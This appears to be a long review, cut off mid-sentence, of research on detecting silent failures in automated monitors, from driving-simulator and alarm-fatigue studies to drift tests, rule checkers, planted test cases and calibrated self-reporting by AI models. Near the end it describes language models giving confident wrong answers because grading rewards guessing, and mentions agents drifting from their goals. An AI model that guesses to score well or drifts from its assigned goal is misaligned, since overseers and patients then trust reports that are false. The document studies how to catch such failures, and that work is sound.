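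Some of the artificial conditions may have made people slower. Real danger, which a simulator lacks, might keep drivers more alert. Mole and colleagues' simulator did not move or make engine sounds, so their drivers lacked cues that might have revealed a failure. On balance, though, people probably noticed failures better in these experiments than they would at work, because the failures were frequent and expected.

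None of these experiments stopped an alarm system during an ordinary control-room shift, but a grid company with a training simulator could run that test. An instructor would stop the alarm program a few hours into a routine exercise, say nothing, and time how long the operators took to notice. Each crew could take the test only once, because they would expect it the next time.

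## Experiments on displays and warnings that announce a failure

Other experiments gave people a prompt that they would not get in a silent failure, either a display of how well the automation was working or a warning that it was about to fail. Most found that people then responded sooner or more safely. In most of these experiments, however, the researchers planned the failures, so they could make the prompt accurate and timely. The results don't show whether a real monitor could do the same.

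### Showing how confident the automation is

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, studied pilots using a neural-network aid for detecting and handling ice on the aircraft. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can both cause a stall, but they call for opposite responses, so bad advice is dangerous. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The others also saw its current confidence and how that had changed over time. The pilots who saw this extra information had fewer icing-related stalls and more often reversed a wrong response.

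A pilot who knows only that an aid is right 70% of the time overall can't tell whether to trust its current advice, but a changing confidence level indicates which advice to doubt. Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to testing an announcement of degraded competence, because the aid kept running while its advice became less trustworthy.

Researchers have since tried similar displays in cars. *Human Automation Coordination* (Hopkins, 2019) reviews several of these experiments, including one by Beller and colleagues (2013). In that experiment, a puzzled cartoon face appeared on the dashboard three seconds before a situation that the car's automatic speed control might not handle. Only some of these situations required the driver to act. The minimum time to collision (the time left before impact if the car had kept its speed) was on average 1.1 seconds longer for drivers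 who saw the face.

Helldin and colleagues (2013) tested a continuous display with 59 drivers in simulated snow. One group saw seven stacked bars that emptied as the car became less able to drive itself. A red marker showed the level below which the car's performance was no longer guaranteed. Drivers with the bars took over faster when they needed to, even though they spent more time looking away from the road.

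Trust rose with the puzzled face and fell with the bars. Neither result is better in itself, because a display should make people trust the automation more when it is working well and less when it is not, and an average trust rating can't show whether either display did this.

In *Automation Transparency*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues measured trust repeatedly as conditions changed. Thirty-four drivers spent 20 minutes in a self-driving car on a simulated motorway, searching for targets on a tablet. Fog, which interferes with a car's sensors, came and went. One group's dashboard showed a beating heart, whose rate rose from 50 beats a minute in clear air to 140 in thick fog. At the end, the automation failed once, with a stopped vehicle ahead. Seven seconds before the car would have hit it, both groups received a request to take over.

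Both groups could see the fog thicken, but only the drivers with the heartbeat display came to trust the car less. They also shifted about 22% of their viewing time from the tablet to the road during the 40 seconds before the failure, while the other group did not. When they took over, their minimum time to collision was 2.8 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds for the others, and they swerved less sharply. They did not react significantly faster to the takeover request, so the benefit probably came from already knowing what was on the road.

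The display also had drawbacks. Drivers with the display completed fewer search tasks, even in clear air, and reported more effort. Before the failure, they spent 12% of their viewing time looking at it, and they disliked having to keep checking it.

### Warnings before predictable and unpredictable failures

Hopkins also ran an experiment comparing a continuous display with a single warning. The 36 participants, aged 25 to 30, had never used automatic speed control or lane keeping, and Hopkins trained them in the systems' limits. In some drives, the lane keeping failed at an intersection, a limit covered in the training. In others, it failed on a straight road, with no sign outside the car that it would. Participants could also work on a tablet task.

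One group received a *take-over request*, an orange picture of hands on a steering wheel, with a loud beep, six seconds before the failure. The other group had seven bars like Helldin's. The bars began to fall noticeably 26 seconds before the failure and crossed the safety threshold six seconds before it, when the same beep sounded. Each driver also drove without a display.

| Display and type of failure | Hands on the wheel before the failure (without display → with display) | Took over before the failure (without display → with display) |
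|---|---|---|
| Take-over request, predictable | 21% → 95% | 5% → 37% |
| Take-over request, unpredictable | 6% → 100% | 0% → 41% |
| Reliability bars, predictable | 47% → 100% | 18% → 94% |
| Reliability bars, unpredictable | 0% → 94% | 0% → 82% |

Almost everyone put their hands on the wheel in time with either display, probably because both used the same beep. With the bars, more drivers took full control early, on average about two seconds sooner than with the take-over request. But the bars also gave 20 seconds' more notice, so this doesn't establish that a continuous display is better than an interruption. An earlier request might have worked as well.

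After an unpredictable failure, either display reduced the time the car spent outside its lane by about 1.6 seconds. These results are a best case, because Hopkins told participants that they could rely on the displays, and the simulator gave the warning before every failure. A real car might use a map to warn of an intersection, but it would have to detect an internal fault before it could warn of one. *Driver Takeover Performance and Monitoring Behavior with Driving Automation* (DeGuzman, Hopkins and Donmez, 2020) similarly distinguishes known system limits from malfunctions.

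### Showing what the car has detected

An undetected fault calls for a different approach. If a car's cameras fail to recognize a pedestrian, the software has no sign of an error, so it can't issue a warning, and its confidence may stay high. But it can still draw a box on the windshield around each object it has recognized. If every car and traffic light has a box but the pedestrian doesn't, the driver can see that something is wrong.

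In this case the driver has to detect the failure by comparing the car's picture of the road with the road itself, so the display doesn't announce the fault. This works only if the driver can see the pedestrian, is looking in the right direction and notices that a box is missing. People generally find it harder to spot a missing feature than an added one. A display of the car's planned path gives a more visible clue, because the line runs straight through the pedestrian.

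Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested both displays with 48 drivers in a moving simulator. Twelve drivers saw colored boxes around the objects the car had detected, 12 saw a green line showing the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds, 12 saw both, and 12 saw neither. Half of each group drove by day and half by night. Each driver was due to meet six silent failures, in which the car was heading for a hazard it had not detected. The car gave no take-over request or other alarm.

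Three of the hazards, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light, were in plain view. The other three were hidden at first, for example behind a parked car. Drivers had about ten seconds from when the hazard, or whatever hid it, came into view until the collision. They had practiced on one silent failure beforehand. After each event, they rated their awareness of the situation and their trust in the car.

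| Display | Awareness, compared with no display | Trust, compared with no display |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes around detected objects | 0.61 points higher | No significant difference |
| Planned path | No significant difference | 15.5 points higher |
| Both | No significant difference | 20.8 points higher |

Awareness scores averaged 5.2, with a maximum of 7, and trust scores averaged about 46. Drivers who saw both displays were significantly less aware than those who saw only the boxes, perhaps because of the clutter.

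The evidence that the displays prevented collisions is weaker. Drivers took over successfully in 186 of the 218 failures in the paper's summary, or about 85%, and the type of display had no significant direct effect on whether they did. Drivers who reported more awareness were more likely to take over. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a path analysis, a statistical method that estimates effects along an assumed chain of causes. It linked all three displays to greater awareness, and greater awareness to more successful takeovers. Only the boxes had a significant indirect effect, through awareness, on how much time remained when drivers took over.

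The path analysis is inconclusive because drivers rated their awareness after they knew how the event had ended. Someone who had just avoided a pedestrian might well remember having been alert. The study may also have been too small to detect a direct benefit. Wang and colleagues calculated that 12 drivers per display gave it only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

The effect of visibility was clearer than that of the display. On average, drivers took over with about one second more to spare when the hazard was in plain view, and about 0.6 seconds less at night than by day. The paper reports lower awareness at night than by day in its statistics, but higher awareness at night in its discussion. The researchers also recorded brain and muscle activity. Higher awareness was associated with brain signals linked to visual attention, but those signals did not explain how the displays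 might affect driving.

Drivers who saw the planned path trusted the car more than those without a display, even though the display had repeatedly shown a path that would hit something. This is worrying because drivers who trust the car more might watch the road less on an ordinary trip, and the display could then make a silent failure more dangerous. The boxes did not have this disadvantage. But Wang and colleagues do not compare how often each display led drivers to take over unnecessarily. In a real car, boxes that flickered or went missing around harmless objects might often have this effect.

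The same method could help with other monitors. On the invented hospital ward, the sepsis panel could list every bed it had scored in the last five minutes, with the readings it had used. A nurse who had just measured a very low blood pressure in bed 7 would notice if the panel still showed a normal one. A similar list would be less useful to a grid operator, because the operator has few ways to check the lines except through the computer.

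### The cost of false announcements

Announcing every suspected failure would reduce misses but add false alarms, and people adjust to both kinds of mistake. In Meyer's terms, misses should weaken reliance, because silence no longer means that all is well, and false alarms should weaken compliance.

*Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (Dixon and Wickens, 2006) reports two experiments, with 32 and 24 participants, in which people flew simulated drones and searched for targets while an automated aid helped them watch for system failures. When an unreliable aid gave false alarms, participants handled system failures less well, as expected if they complied less with its alarms. When it missed failures, they did worse on their other tasks, presumably because they spent more time checking the gauges themselves.

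The two effects overlap. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley gave 32 students a tracking task and a monitoring task with an imperfect aid. False alarms hurt overall performance more than misses did. False alarms weakened both compliance and reliance, while misses seemed to weaken only reliance.

False fault announcements could therefore also make operators less willing to rely on a working monitor. Each one they believe makes them do a round of manual checks. When the monitor misses a failure, operators wrongly assume that all is well. A threshold for announcing faults has to balance these harms, and the right balance depends heavily on how often the monitor really fails.

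Suppose the ward's sepsis program tests itself every five minutes, or 28,800 times in 100 days. The program fails once in that time, and the test always detects the failure. But one test in 1,000 reports a fault when the program is working. Even at that low rate, the test would produce about 29 false announcements for every true one, so about 97% of the announcements a nurse hears would be false.

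Waiting for a second failed test before announcing the fault would help, at the cost of a five-minute delay:

| Rule for announcing a fault | False announcements in 100 days | True announcements | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failed test | 29 | 1 | 3% |
| Two in a row, if false results are independent | 0.03 | 1 | 97% |
| Two in a row, if one false result in ten repeats | 2.9 | 1 | 26% |

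The last row is probably more realistic than the middle one, because a cause such as a congested network can easily last five minutes. The more reliable the monitor is, the smaller the share of announcements that are true. Under the simplest rule, about a quarter would be true if the monitor failed every ten days, but only about one in 500 if it failed once in five years.

People seem to adjust to such odds. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found that most participants responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true. Nurses who did the same under the simplest rule would ignore nearly all the announcements, probably including the real one.

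### Alarm fatigue at work

The best-known field evidence comes from hospitals. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew et al., 2014) counted every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 intensive-care patients over 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 187 a day per bed were audible. Specialists reviewed 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms and found that 89% were false.

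About 790,000 of the alarms, or 31%, were technical, meaning they concerned the equipment or its connection to the patient. Fault announcements can therefore be a large part of an alarm problem. Many of these alarms may have been accurate, since a loose electrode stops the monitor from reading the heart, but nurses can't attend to hundreds of thousands of alarms even if they are accurate.

Bonafide and colleagues (2015) examined whether alarms that require no action make nurses respond more slowly, which Drew and colleagues' count does not show. Their study, *Association between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital*, used 210 hours of video of 36 nurses. On the ordinary ward, 99% of the alarms about patients required no action. The more such alarms a nurse had received in the previous two hours, the longer they took to respond to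 the next one. The nurses may also have been busier at those times, so the alarms might not account for the whole delay.

Wickens and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, analyzed 495 alerts that warned US controllers of aircraft getting too close, 45% of which were false. Controllers at centers with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no evidence that they ignored true alerts or reacted to them more slowly. Controllers had often already begun to separate the aircraft before the alert sounded.

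The controllers could judge whether an alert was true by looking at the aircraft on radar, but a ward nurse who reads that the sepsis program may have failed has no similar way to check. A button that ran a known-answer test on demand would give the nurse one, and would make an occasional false announcement much easier to deal with.

### Which form of announcement works best

Few experiments compare one form of announcement with another, all else equal, but the evidence favors combining a quiet, continuous display with an interruption. A display alone takes up attention, as Kunze and colleagues found, and a more detailed one can take up more. Hopkins describes a study in which drivers preferred a display with six indicators to a simpler one, but spent significantly more time looking at it instead of the road. An interruption alone gives people little time to prepare and may startle them.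 Hopkins's bars combined the two, falling silently and then beeping at the threshold.

A graded display can be more useful than a yes-or-no one if people have more than two responses to choose from. In Kunze and colleagues' experiment, drivers adjusted both their trust and their work on the tablet as the heartbeat moved through four levels. In another study that Hopkins reviews, drivers braked an average of four seconds sooner with a bar that changed from green to yellow to red than with no display. Neither experiment compared the graded display with a yes-or-no one. On the hospital ward, one failed self-test could change the color of a status light, and a second could sound an alarm. More levels would probably not help, because the nurses would have no additional responses to match them.

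Sound matters most when the operator is looking elsewhere. In studies that Hopkins reviews, drivers reacted faster and kept to their lane better with a combined sound and visual warning than with a visual one alone. One study found faster reactions to vibration alone than to sound or a visual warning alone, but another found faster reactions to sound and visual warnings together than to vibration. These differences matter to a driver with a few seconds to act. A control room operator usually has minutes, so it is more important that the announcement reaches the right room and continues until somebody responds, unlike the one-second series of chirps on the *Royal Majesty*.

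Direct tests of how to display stale data seem to be very rare, although standards and software have marked such data for decades. None of the experiments described here froze a reading and compared ways of marking it. The closest is Finger and Bisantz's *Utilizing Graphical Formats to Convey Uncertainty in a Decision-Making Task* (2002), in which participants decided whether objects on a radar screen were friendly or hostile. Those who saw only icons degraded to show uncertainty did as well as or better than those who also saw numerical probabilities. This suggests that people can use a change in appearance without a number, but uncertainty about what an object is differs from uncertainty about whether a reading is still true.

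The case for marking stale data in a particular way therefore depends mostly on reasoning. Greying out a value makes the problem visible at a glance, but does not show how old the value is. A timestamp does, but only if the operator compares it with a clock and remembers how often the value should change. Displaying the age, as in "40 minutes old", avoids the comparison with a clock. Removing the value prevents anyone from mistaking it for a current one, but also hides the last good reading, which an operator may need. A grey value with its age beside it seems the best compromise. A training simulator could test this by freezing one reading and counting how many operators act on it under each design.

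An announcement can also include an instruction. *When there is no rush to take over* (2026) tested multi-stage take-over requests for handovers the car could predict well in advance. The benefits were largest for women and for drivers who didn't respond until the command stage. People can also follow a request without understanding it. Hopkins cites an experiment in which drivers took over successfully when the automation reached its limits, but most couldn't explain the reason for the request.

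Instructions are riskier than status reports when the system giving them may be wrong. In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a display that reported where the ice was, and nine had one that told them what to do. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When the displays were wrong, pilots who had them did worse than those with no aid, and pilots given commands did worst.

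Designers can usually avoid this danger by choosing an instruction that is safe to follow even if the fault report is false. If a display read "No new sepsis scores since 02:10. Check every patient by hand" and the program was in fact working, the nurses would lose some time. An instruction to stop a treatment or shut down part of a power grid would need much stronger evidence that the monitor had failed.

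## Tests that detect an AI monitor's loss of competence from outside

Heartbeats and timestamps show only that the sepsis program on the invented ward ran and that its data were recent. They would not reveal that it was missing half the heart patients who develop sepsis. The eventual diagnoses would, but they take days to confirm, and a patient whose sepsis everyone missed may never be diagnosed correctly. Researchers have therefore developed tests that give results sooner, by looking for changes in the data the monitor receives, checking its answers against fixed rules, or giving it planted cases with known answers.

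### Changes in the inputs

An AI model learns from one set of data and may do badly on data of another kind. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of detecting such a *shift*. The method that worked best overall has four steps:

1. Set aside data from a time when the model was known to work, and collect a batch of recent data.
2. Reduce each item to a few numbers, because an image has too many pixels to compare one by one. The best choice was the model's own output, the probability it gives to each possible answer.
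3. For each of these numbers, compare the spread of values in the old and new data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the two cumulative curves and calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap that large.
4. Raise an alarm if the smallest of these probabilities is below 5% divided by the number of comparisons. With ten possible answers, the limit is 0.5%.

Rabanser and colleagues tried this on images of handwritten digits and everyday objects that they had altered in various ways. The test detected 19% of these shifts from 10 images, 47% from 100 and 79% from 10,000. It caught about half of the large shifts with 20 images, but needed 10,000 to catch the same share of small ones.

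Some of the shifts the test found were harmless. In one experiment, the model learned from photographs of objects taken from one side and then received photographs taken from the other. The test correctly reported a shift, but the model's accuracy did not suffer. The test also found a shift between the two standard parts of a well-known collection of handwritten digits, partly because the sixes in one part leaned slightly to the right.

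A shift in the inputs lowers accuracy only if it brings more cases of the kind the model often gets wrong. Suppose the sepsis program is right about 95% of ordinary patients and 60% of heart patients. If heart patients go from 10% of the ward to 40%, its accuracy falls from 91.5% to 81%. If the share of young patients grows by the same amount instead, and the program is right about 95% of them too, its accuracy doesn't change, though the inputs have changed a great deal in both cases. Accuracy can also fall while the inputs look the same, for example if a new drug changes what a given set of readings means, and no test of the inputs alone will detect that.

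Newer methods try to respond only to harmful shifts. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) presents one for prior-fitted networks (PFNs), AI models that classify the rows of a table. The method briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its own first answers on a batch of new cases while staying right on familiar cases with known answers. These goals conflict when the new batch resembles the familiar cases, and the model then makes more errors on the familiar cases. If the new batch is different, the model can change its answers there with little effect elsewhere, so an unusually low error on the familiar cases is the warning sign. To decide what counts as unusual, the method first repeats the retraining on 50 batches known to be normal.

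Nguyen and colleagues compared their method with 15 others on 14 datasets. They counted a shift as harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points, which seven of the 14 did. One older method, which measures how far new cases lie from familiar ones, flagged at least 95% of the batches in six of the seven harmful shifts. But it also flagged virtually every batch in five of the seven harmless ones. The better version of the new method flagged at least 99% of the batches in six harmful shifts and 71% in the seventh. It stayed silent at least three-quarters of the time in five of the seven harmless shifts.

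In the remaining two harmless shifts, however, the new method raised an alarm almost every time. In one of them, accuracy had fallen by 4.4 points, so the alarm was defensible. In the other, on hospital readmissions of diabetes patients, accuracy had risen by 2.3 points. Nguyen and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can separate harmful from harmless shifts perfectly, because such methods respond to changes anywhere in the data, while accuracy depends only on the cases the model gets wrong. The published detection rates may also be slightly too high, because the researchers used examples of shifted data to choose one of the settings.

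An alarm about the inputs therefore justifies checking the monitor's answers, but not announcing that it has lost competence. Rabanser and colleagues suggest having an expert label the new cases that look least like the old ones, then checking the model's answers against those labels. In their experiments, this gave a good estimate of accuracy using only between a thousandth and a hundredth of the cases. On the ward, a doctor might review the 20 most unusual recent patients.

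### Rules for the outputs

A program can also check whether a monitor's outputs obey a *specification*, a precise statement of what they must look like. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, built such a checker, called FAME, for an image-recognition model that spots pedestrians for a simulated self-driving car. While an object that the model has labelled a pedestrian is within 30 meters ahead, the model must detect it with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of video frames. The checker counts how many recent frames meet the confidence requirement and reports a violation if the share falls below 90%. It uses less than 0.1% as much processor time as the model.

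In 100 ordinary driving scenarios, the checker raised no false alarms, though Yang and Wang calculate that the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. They then ran 100 hard scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The model failed without any sign of trouble in 31 of these, and the checker caught 29 of the failures. In one, the car turned into low sun and the model stopped detecting a nearby pedestrian for 12 frames. The checker reported that a pedestrian had vanished without leaving the area.

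In the two failures that the checker missed, the model had confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The rule covered only objects labelled as pedestrians, so neither failure violated it. Yang and Wang propose another rule that the model must never label a real pedestrian a statue. A simulator can apply that rule because it has the true identity of every object. A car on the road would need independent evidence, perhaps from a heat-sensing camera.

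Yang and Wang measured the model's failures against the same safety requirement that the checker enforced, so the 94% detection rate reveals little about dangerous errors outside that requirement. The test also included only 31 failures, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 99%.

A rule can miss the same cases as the system it checks. On the ward, a rule might require a high score for anyone with a fever, low blood pressure and a racing pulse. It would miss the same heart patients as the AI system, because their medication slows the pulse. Removing the pulse condition would cover these patients but cause more false alarms.

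Rules work best when a program can recompute the right answer. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) tested two such rules on software agents, which are AI programs that carry out a task in several steps using tools such as databases. One check recalculated the total in an agent's answer from the data its tools had returned, and another confirmed that the agent had made every required request. The first caught 60% of failures and the two together caught 96%, with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. A statistical monitor that looked for unusual behavior in the same runs caught 54% of failures and raised false alarms in 17% of healthy runs. The recalculation check would not work for a sepsis score, which has no such total to recompute.

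Another AI model can check an agent's work when nobody can write a rule for doing so. Dubey had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judge the agents' work, and it caught 55% of the failures with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It caught every agent that had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those working from corrupted information. The statistical monitor caught all the corrupted cases in that set of runs, so using both would be more useful than using either alone.

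### Planted cases

At airports, software inserts images of weapons and explosives into X-rays of real bags to check whether screeners notice them. This kind of known-answer test also works on AI monitors. On the ward, a tester could add an imaginary patient with readings from a past sepsis case and see whether the program raises an alert. Unlike an input test, this measures detection directly, and the tester doesn't have to wait for a diagnosis.

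If a monitor misses a share m of the planted cases, the probability that it catches n of them in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. For a miss rate of 1% and 300 cases, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if a monitor catches all 300, the tester can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 1% of such cases. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of cases caught in a row, so 30 catches show only that the miss rate is below about 10%. A single miss among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

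Recognizing a large decline takes far fewer tests. Suppose the monitor detects 95% of planted cases when it is healthy and 60% when it has degraded. A degraded monitor is eight times as likely to miss a case (40% against 5%), so each miss multiplies the odds that it has degraded by 8. Each pass multiplies them by 0.63, which is 60% divided by 95%. A degraded monitor will typically miss about five cases in 12, which multiplies the odds by 8⁵ × 0.63⁷, or about 1,300. A dozen tests are therefore usually enough to go from even odds to more than 1,000 to 1. If the tester starts with odds of only 1 to 1,000 that the monitor has degraded, reaching the same final odds takes about 25 tests.

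Smaller declines take much longer to confirm:

| Detection falls from 95% to | Each miss multiplies the odds by | Each pass multiplies the odds by | Average tests to go from even odds to 1,000 to 1 | Time with one test an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8 | 0.63 | 12 | Half a day |
| 80% | 4 | 0.84 | 49 | 2 days |
| 90% | 2 | 0.95 | 334 | 2 weeks |

These figures assume that the tester starts counting when the decline begins, but nobody knows in advance when that will be. If the count includes 100 earlier tests of the healthy monitor, the odds will take about 60 tests of the degraded one to get back to even. The usual solution is a *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, which resets the odds to even whenever they fall below that. Dubey's statistical monitor uses a version of it. With a CUSUM alarm threshold of 1,000 to 1, false alarms will be at least 1,000 tests apart on average. That is about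 six weeks with hourly tests, but only three and a half days with a test every five minutes. Frequent testing finds a decline sooner, but it needs a higher threshold to avoid too many false announcements.

### When planted cases differ from real ones

The arithmetic applies to real cases only if they are as easy for the monitor to detect as the planted ones. Suppose the sepsis program has passed 300 tests, all based on ordinary patients. If a fifth of the real sepsis cases are heart patients and the program misses half of those, its true miss rate could be almost 11%, although the limit calculated from the tests was 1%.

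In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) built a detector that learns from video what a surgical robot's successful movements look like. They tested it on 230 failures they had induced, for example by making the robot open its gripper, and on 90 that occurred naturally. With a camera on the robot's wrist, the detector caught 98.7% of the induced failures and 87.8% of the natural ones. Tests on induced failures alone would have suggested that it misses about 1 in 77, but it missed about 1 in 8 of the natural ones. The two groups contained different kinds of failure, which probably explains much of the gap, but a tester who invents cases to plant also risks choosing kinds that differ from natural failures and so overestimating how many of those a monitor will catch.

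Dubey found a wider gap in software agents. The statistical monitors detected many of the faults he injected, such as agents stuck in a loop. But when he applied them without recalibration to runs with no injected faults, they were no better than guessing, and sometimes worse, at telling failed runs from successful ones. These results come from small samples because some kinds of natural failure were rare. For example, the agents hallucinated only nine times in 175 such runs.

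Testers often base planted cases on past failures, which mainly protects against repeats. Wu reviewed 15 incidents in his AI assistant and found that his automated checks had prevented none of them. The new checks he then added based on those incidents blocked 87% of them from happening again.

A hospital could reduce the gap by taking its planted cases from recently confirmed patients and counting passes separately for each group, including heart patients. But establishing a 1% limit for ten groups would take 3,000 passes, and the smaller groups may not have enough confirmed cases. The hospital should also plant some cases from healthy patients, because a program that raised an alert for everyone would pass every sepsis test.

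### Setting the threshold

Each of these tests produces a number, and someone has to choose the threshold at which it triggers a fault announcement. Like setting a watchdog's time-out, this means trading false alarms against delay. *Progress Probes P²* (2026), a paper on monitoring robots, makes the trade-off explicit with a parameter that sets the relative weight of false alarms and delay.

A simple way to set the threshold is to use the highest score from a set of successful runs. Huang and colleagues used 19 successful runs for each task. If a 20th successful run is like the others, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new run has a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold. In their tests, two of 80 successful runs set off a false alarm. The detector caught 95.6% of failures, on average about a second after they began.

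This guarantee lasts only as long as normal operation stays the same. Dubey set a threshold for agents running on one AI model, then switched them to another model for the same tasks, and the monitor raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Resetting the threshold using runs from the new model restored most of the monitor's ability to tell good runs from bad. Any update to an AI monitor may therefore require new thresholds for the tests that check it. Without them, the first fault announced after an update may be a false alarm caused by the update.

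Tests that control false alarms strictly can be slow. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that tracks a model's average error using a few cases with known answers and many without. A second AI model guesses the missing answers, and the known ones are used to correct for its bias. The method raises an alarm only when even a cautious low estimate of the average error exceeds the permitted limit. This keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm below a level chosen in advance.

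Zhang and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier by gradually adding noise to its images. At each step they supplied one image with a known answer and 15 without. The average error crossed the limit at step 600, and the alarm came at about step 760. A method that used only the images with known answers raised an alarm at about step 800, and one that used no known answers raised none during the test. In another test, a language model started receiving harder questions at step 200. Its average error crossed the limit at step 280, but the alarm came only at about step 500.

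Part of this delay comes from averaging over the model's whole history. If a monitor's error rate jumps to 15% after 1,000 steps at 5%, its overall average will take another 1,000 steps to reach 10%. An average over recent steps would react faster but vary more by chance. For a monitor that has worked well for years, a designer should probably accept that variation, because the long good record would otherwise hide a sudden decline for months.

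### Warning the operator or withdrawing the monitor

Research on harmful shifts has mostly focused on detecting them rather than responding to them. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reviews several methods from 2024 and 2025 and finds that none connects its result to a response procedure. An organization can warn operators and leave the monitor running, or withdraw it and use a fallback. Withdrawal is usually more disruptive, so a false alarm that triggers it does more harm.

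Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculated the time saved and lost when simulated robot arms stopped, reset and started again whenever a monitor predicted failure. In one set of runs, about 14% of attempts failed. Stopping a failing attempt early saved about 0.09 of the time a reset takes. A false alarm lost about 1.24 times the reset time, because the robot also had to repeat a task it would have completed. One monitor caught 88% of the failures, but to break even it could raise false alarms on only 1% of successful attempts. It raised them on 7.25%, so the robot would have done better without it. Even a detector that recognized every failure immediately would have broken even at a false alarm rate of only 2.0% to 3.3%, depending on the robot's control model and the timing of the false alarms.

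Standard measures of accuracy and timing would not have revealed this problem. The monitors came out ahead on these measures in 61 of 75 comparisons, but none of 15 comparisons showed that stopping on their alarms led to a smaller loss than ignoring them. The extra loss fell by a factor of between 3 and 13 when the alarm made the robot pause, back away and continue instead of stopping, although no monitor showed a clear net benefit. With a deliberately weakened control model that failed in 34% of attempts, stopping on one monitor's alarms did reduce the loss slightly.

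A failure in these simulations only wasted time, while a missed case of sepsis can kill a patient. A hospital could therefore accept many more false alarms than Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues allow. The same kind of calculation often favors warning staff over switching the program off. A sepsis program whose detection rate has fallen from 95% to 60% still finds three cases in five, and switching it off would mean missing those unless the nurses found them by hand. Switching it off makes more sense if its alerts have become misleading or if the hospital has a tested backup.

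Bholani (2026), in *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents*, describes agents that stop using a failed tool, look for another route to their goal, and ask for help if they can't find one. But they switch only after a time-out, an error message or a refused connection, so they would keep using a tool that returned wrong answers on time. Dubey's checks can detect some wrong answers. When they flagged a run, his system retried from the last step at which the agent had gathered facts. This rescued 45% of the failed runs, compared with 16% when the agent retried without that help.

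An announcement based on these tests should include the evidence and the group of cases it concerns. FAME's reports already include the broken rule, the size of the violation, the signals involved and a suggested repair, but they are meant mainly for other software. A version for nurses might read: "Since Monday, the sepsis monitor has missed 5 of 12 test cases with a slowed pulse. Keep responding to its alerts, but check all heart patients by hand."

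## Training AI systems to report their own degraded competence

Planted cases take staff time, and they measure a monitor's performance on a whole group of patients. A monitor that could judge its own competence could immediately warn a nurse about an individual patient it was likely to misjudge. AI systems that write text can already produce such a warning, but it is difficult to train them to produce it exactly when it is true.

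Most of the research concerns language models that answer questions, not monitors that raise alarms, and it mostly examines single answers. Degraded competence is a lasting condition, but doubts about many single answers can together be evidence of it. If the ward's sepsis program normally marked 2% of its scores as unreliable, and the share rose to 20% among heart patients, a simple counter could detect the rise and announce a fault.

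### Calibration and abstention

A system is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. *Abstention* means declining to answer, for example with "I don't know" or "not enough data to score this patient".

Calibration on average is not enough for a monitor. The sepsis program, which is right about 95% of ordinary patients and 60% of heart patients, could attach its overall accuracy of 91.5% to every score. It would be calibrated, but that figure would not help nurses decide whom to check. If more heart patients then arrived, the program's accuracy would fall and its stated confidence would not change. If it instead reported 95% for ordinary patients and 60% for heart patients, it would stay calibrated, and its average confidence would fall along with its accuracy.

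In an early study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that Anthropic's larger models were well calibrated on suitably formatted multiple-choice and true/false questions. For open questions, they had a model propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true, a measure they called P(True). The estimates improved when the model first saw several of its own attempts.

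They also trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, the probability that they knew it. This probability rose when the prompt included relevant source material, so it might also fall when a monitor loses some of its inputs. But the predictions were poorly calibrated on new kinds of task, so a monitor's predictions might also be poorly calibrated when its ward starts admitting a new kind of patient.

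### Why guessing pays

Language models often give a confident wrong answer when they could abstain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates.

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess when unsure partly because of how developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A model with probability *p* of being right therefore earns *p* points on average by guessing and none by abstaining, so guessing scores better however small *p* is. Training a model to score well on such tests teaches it to guess. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

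Their solution is to penalize wrong answers. The tester chooses a confidence threshold *t* and states it in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The average score from answering is then

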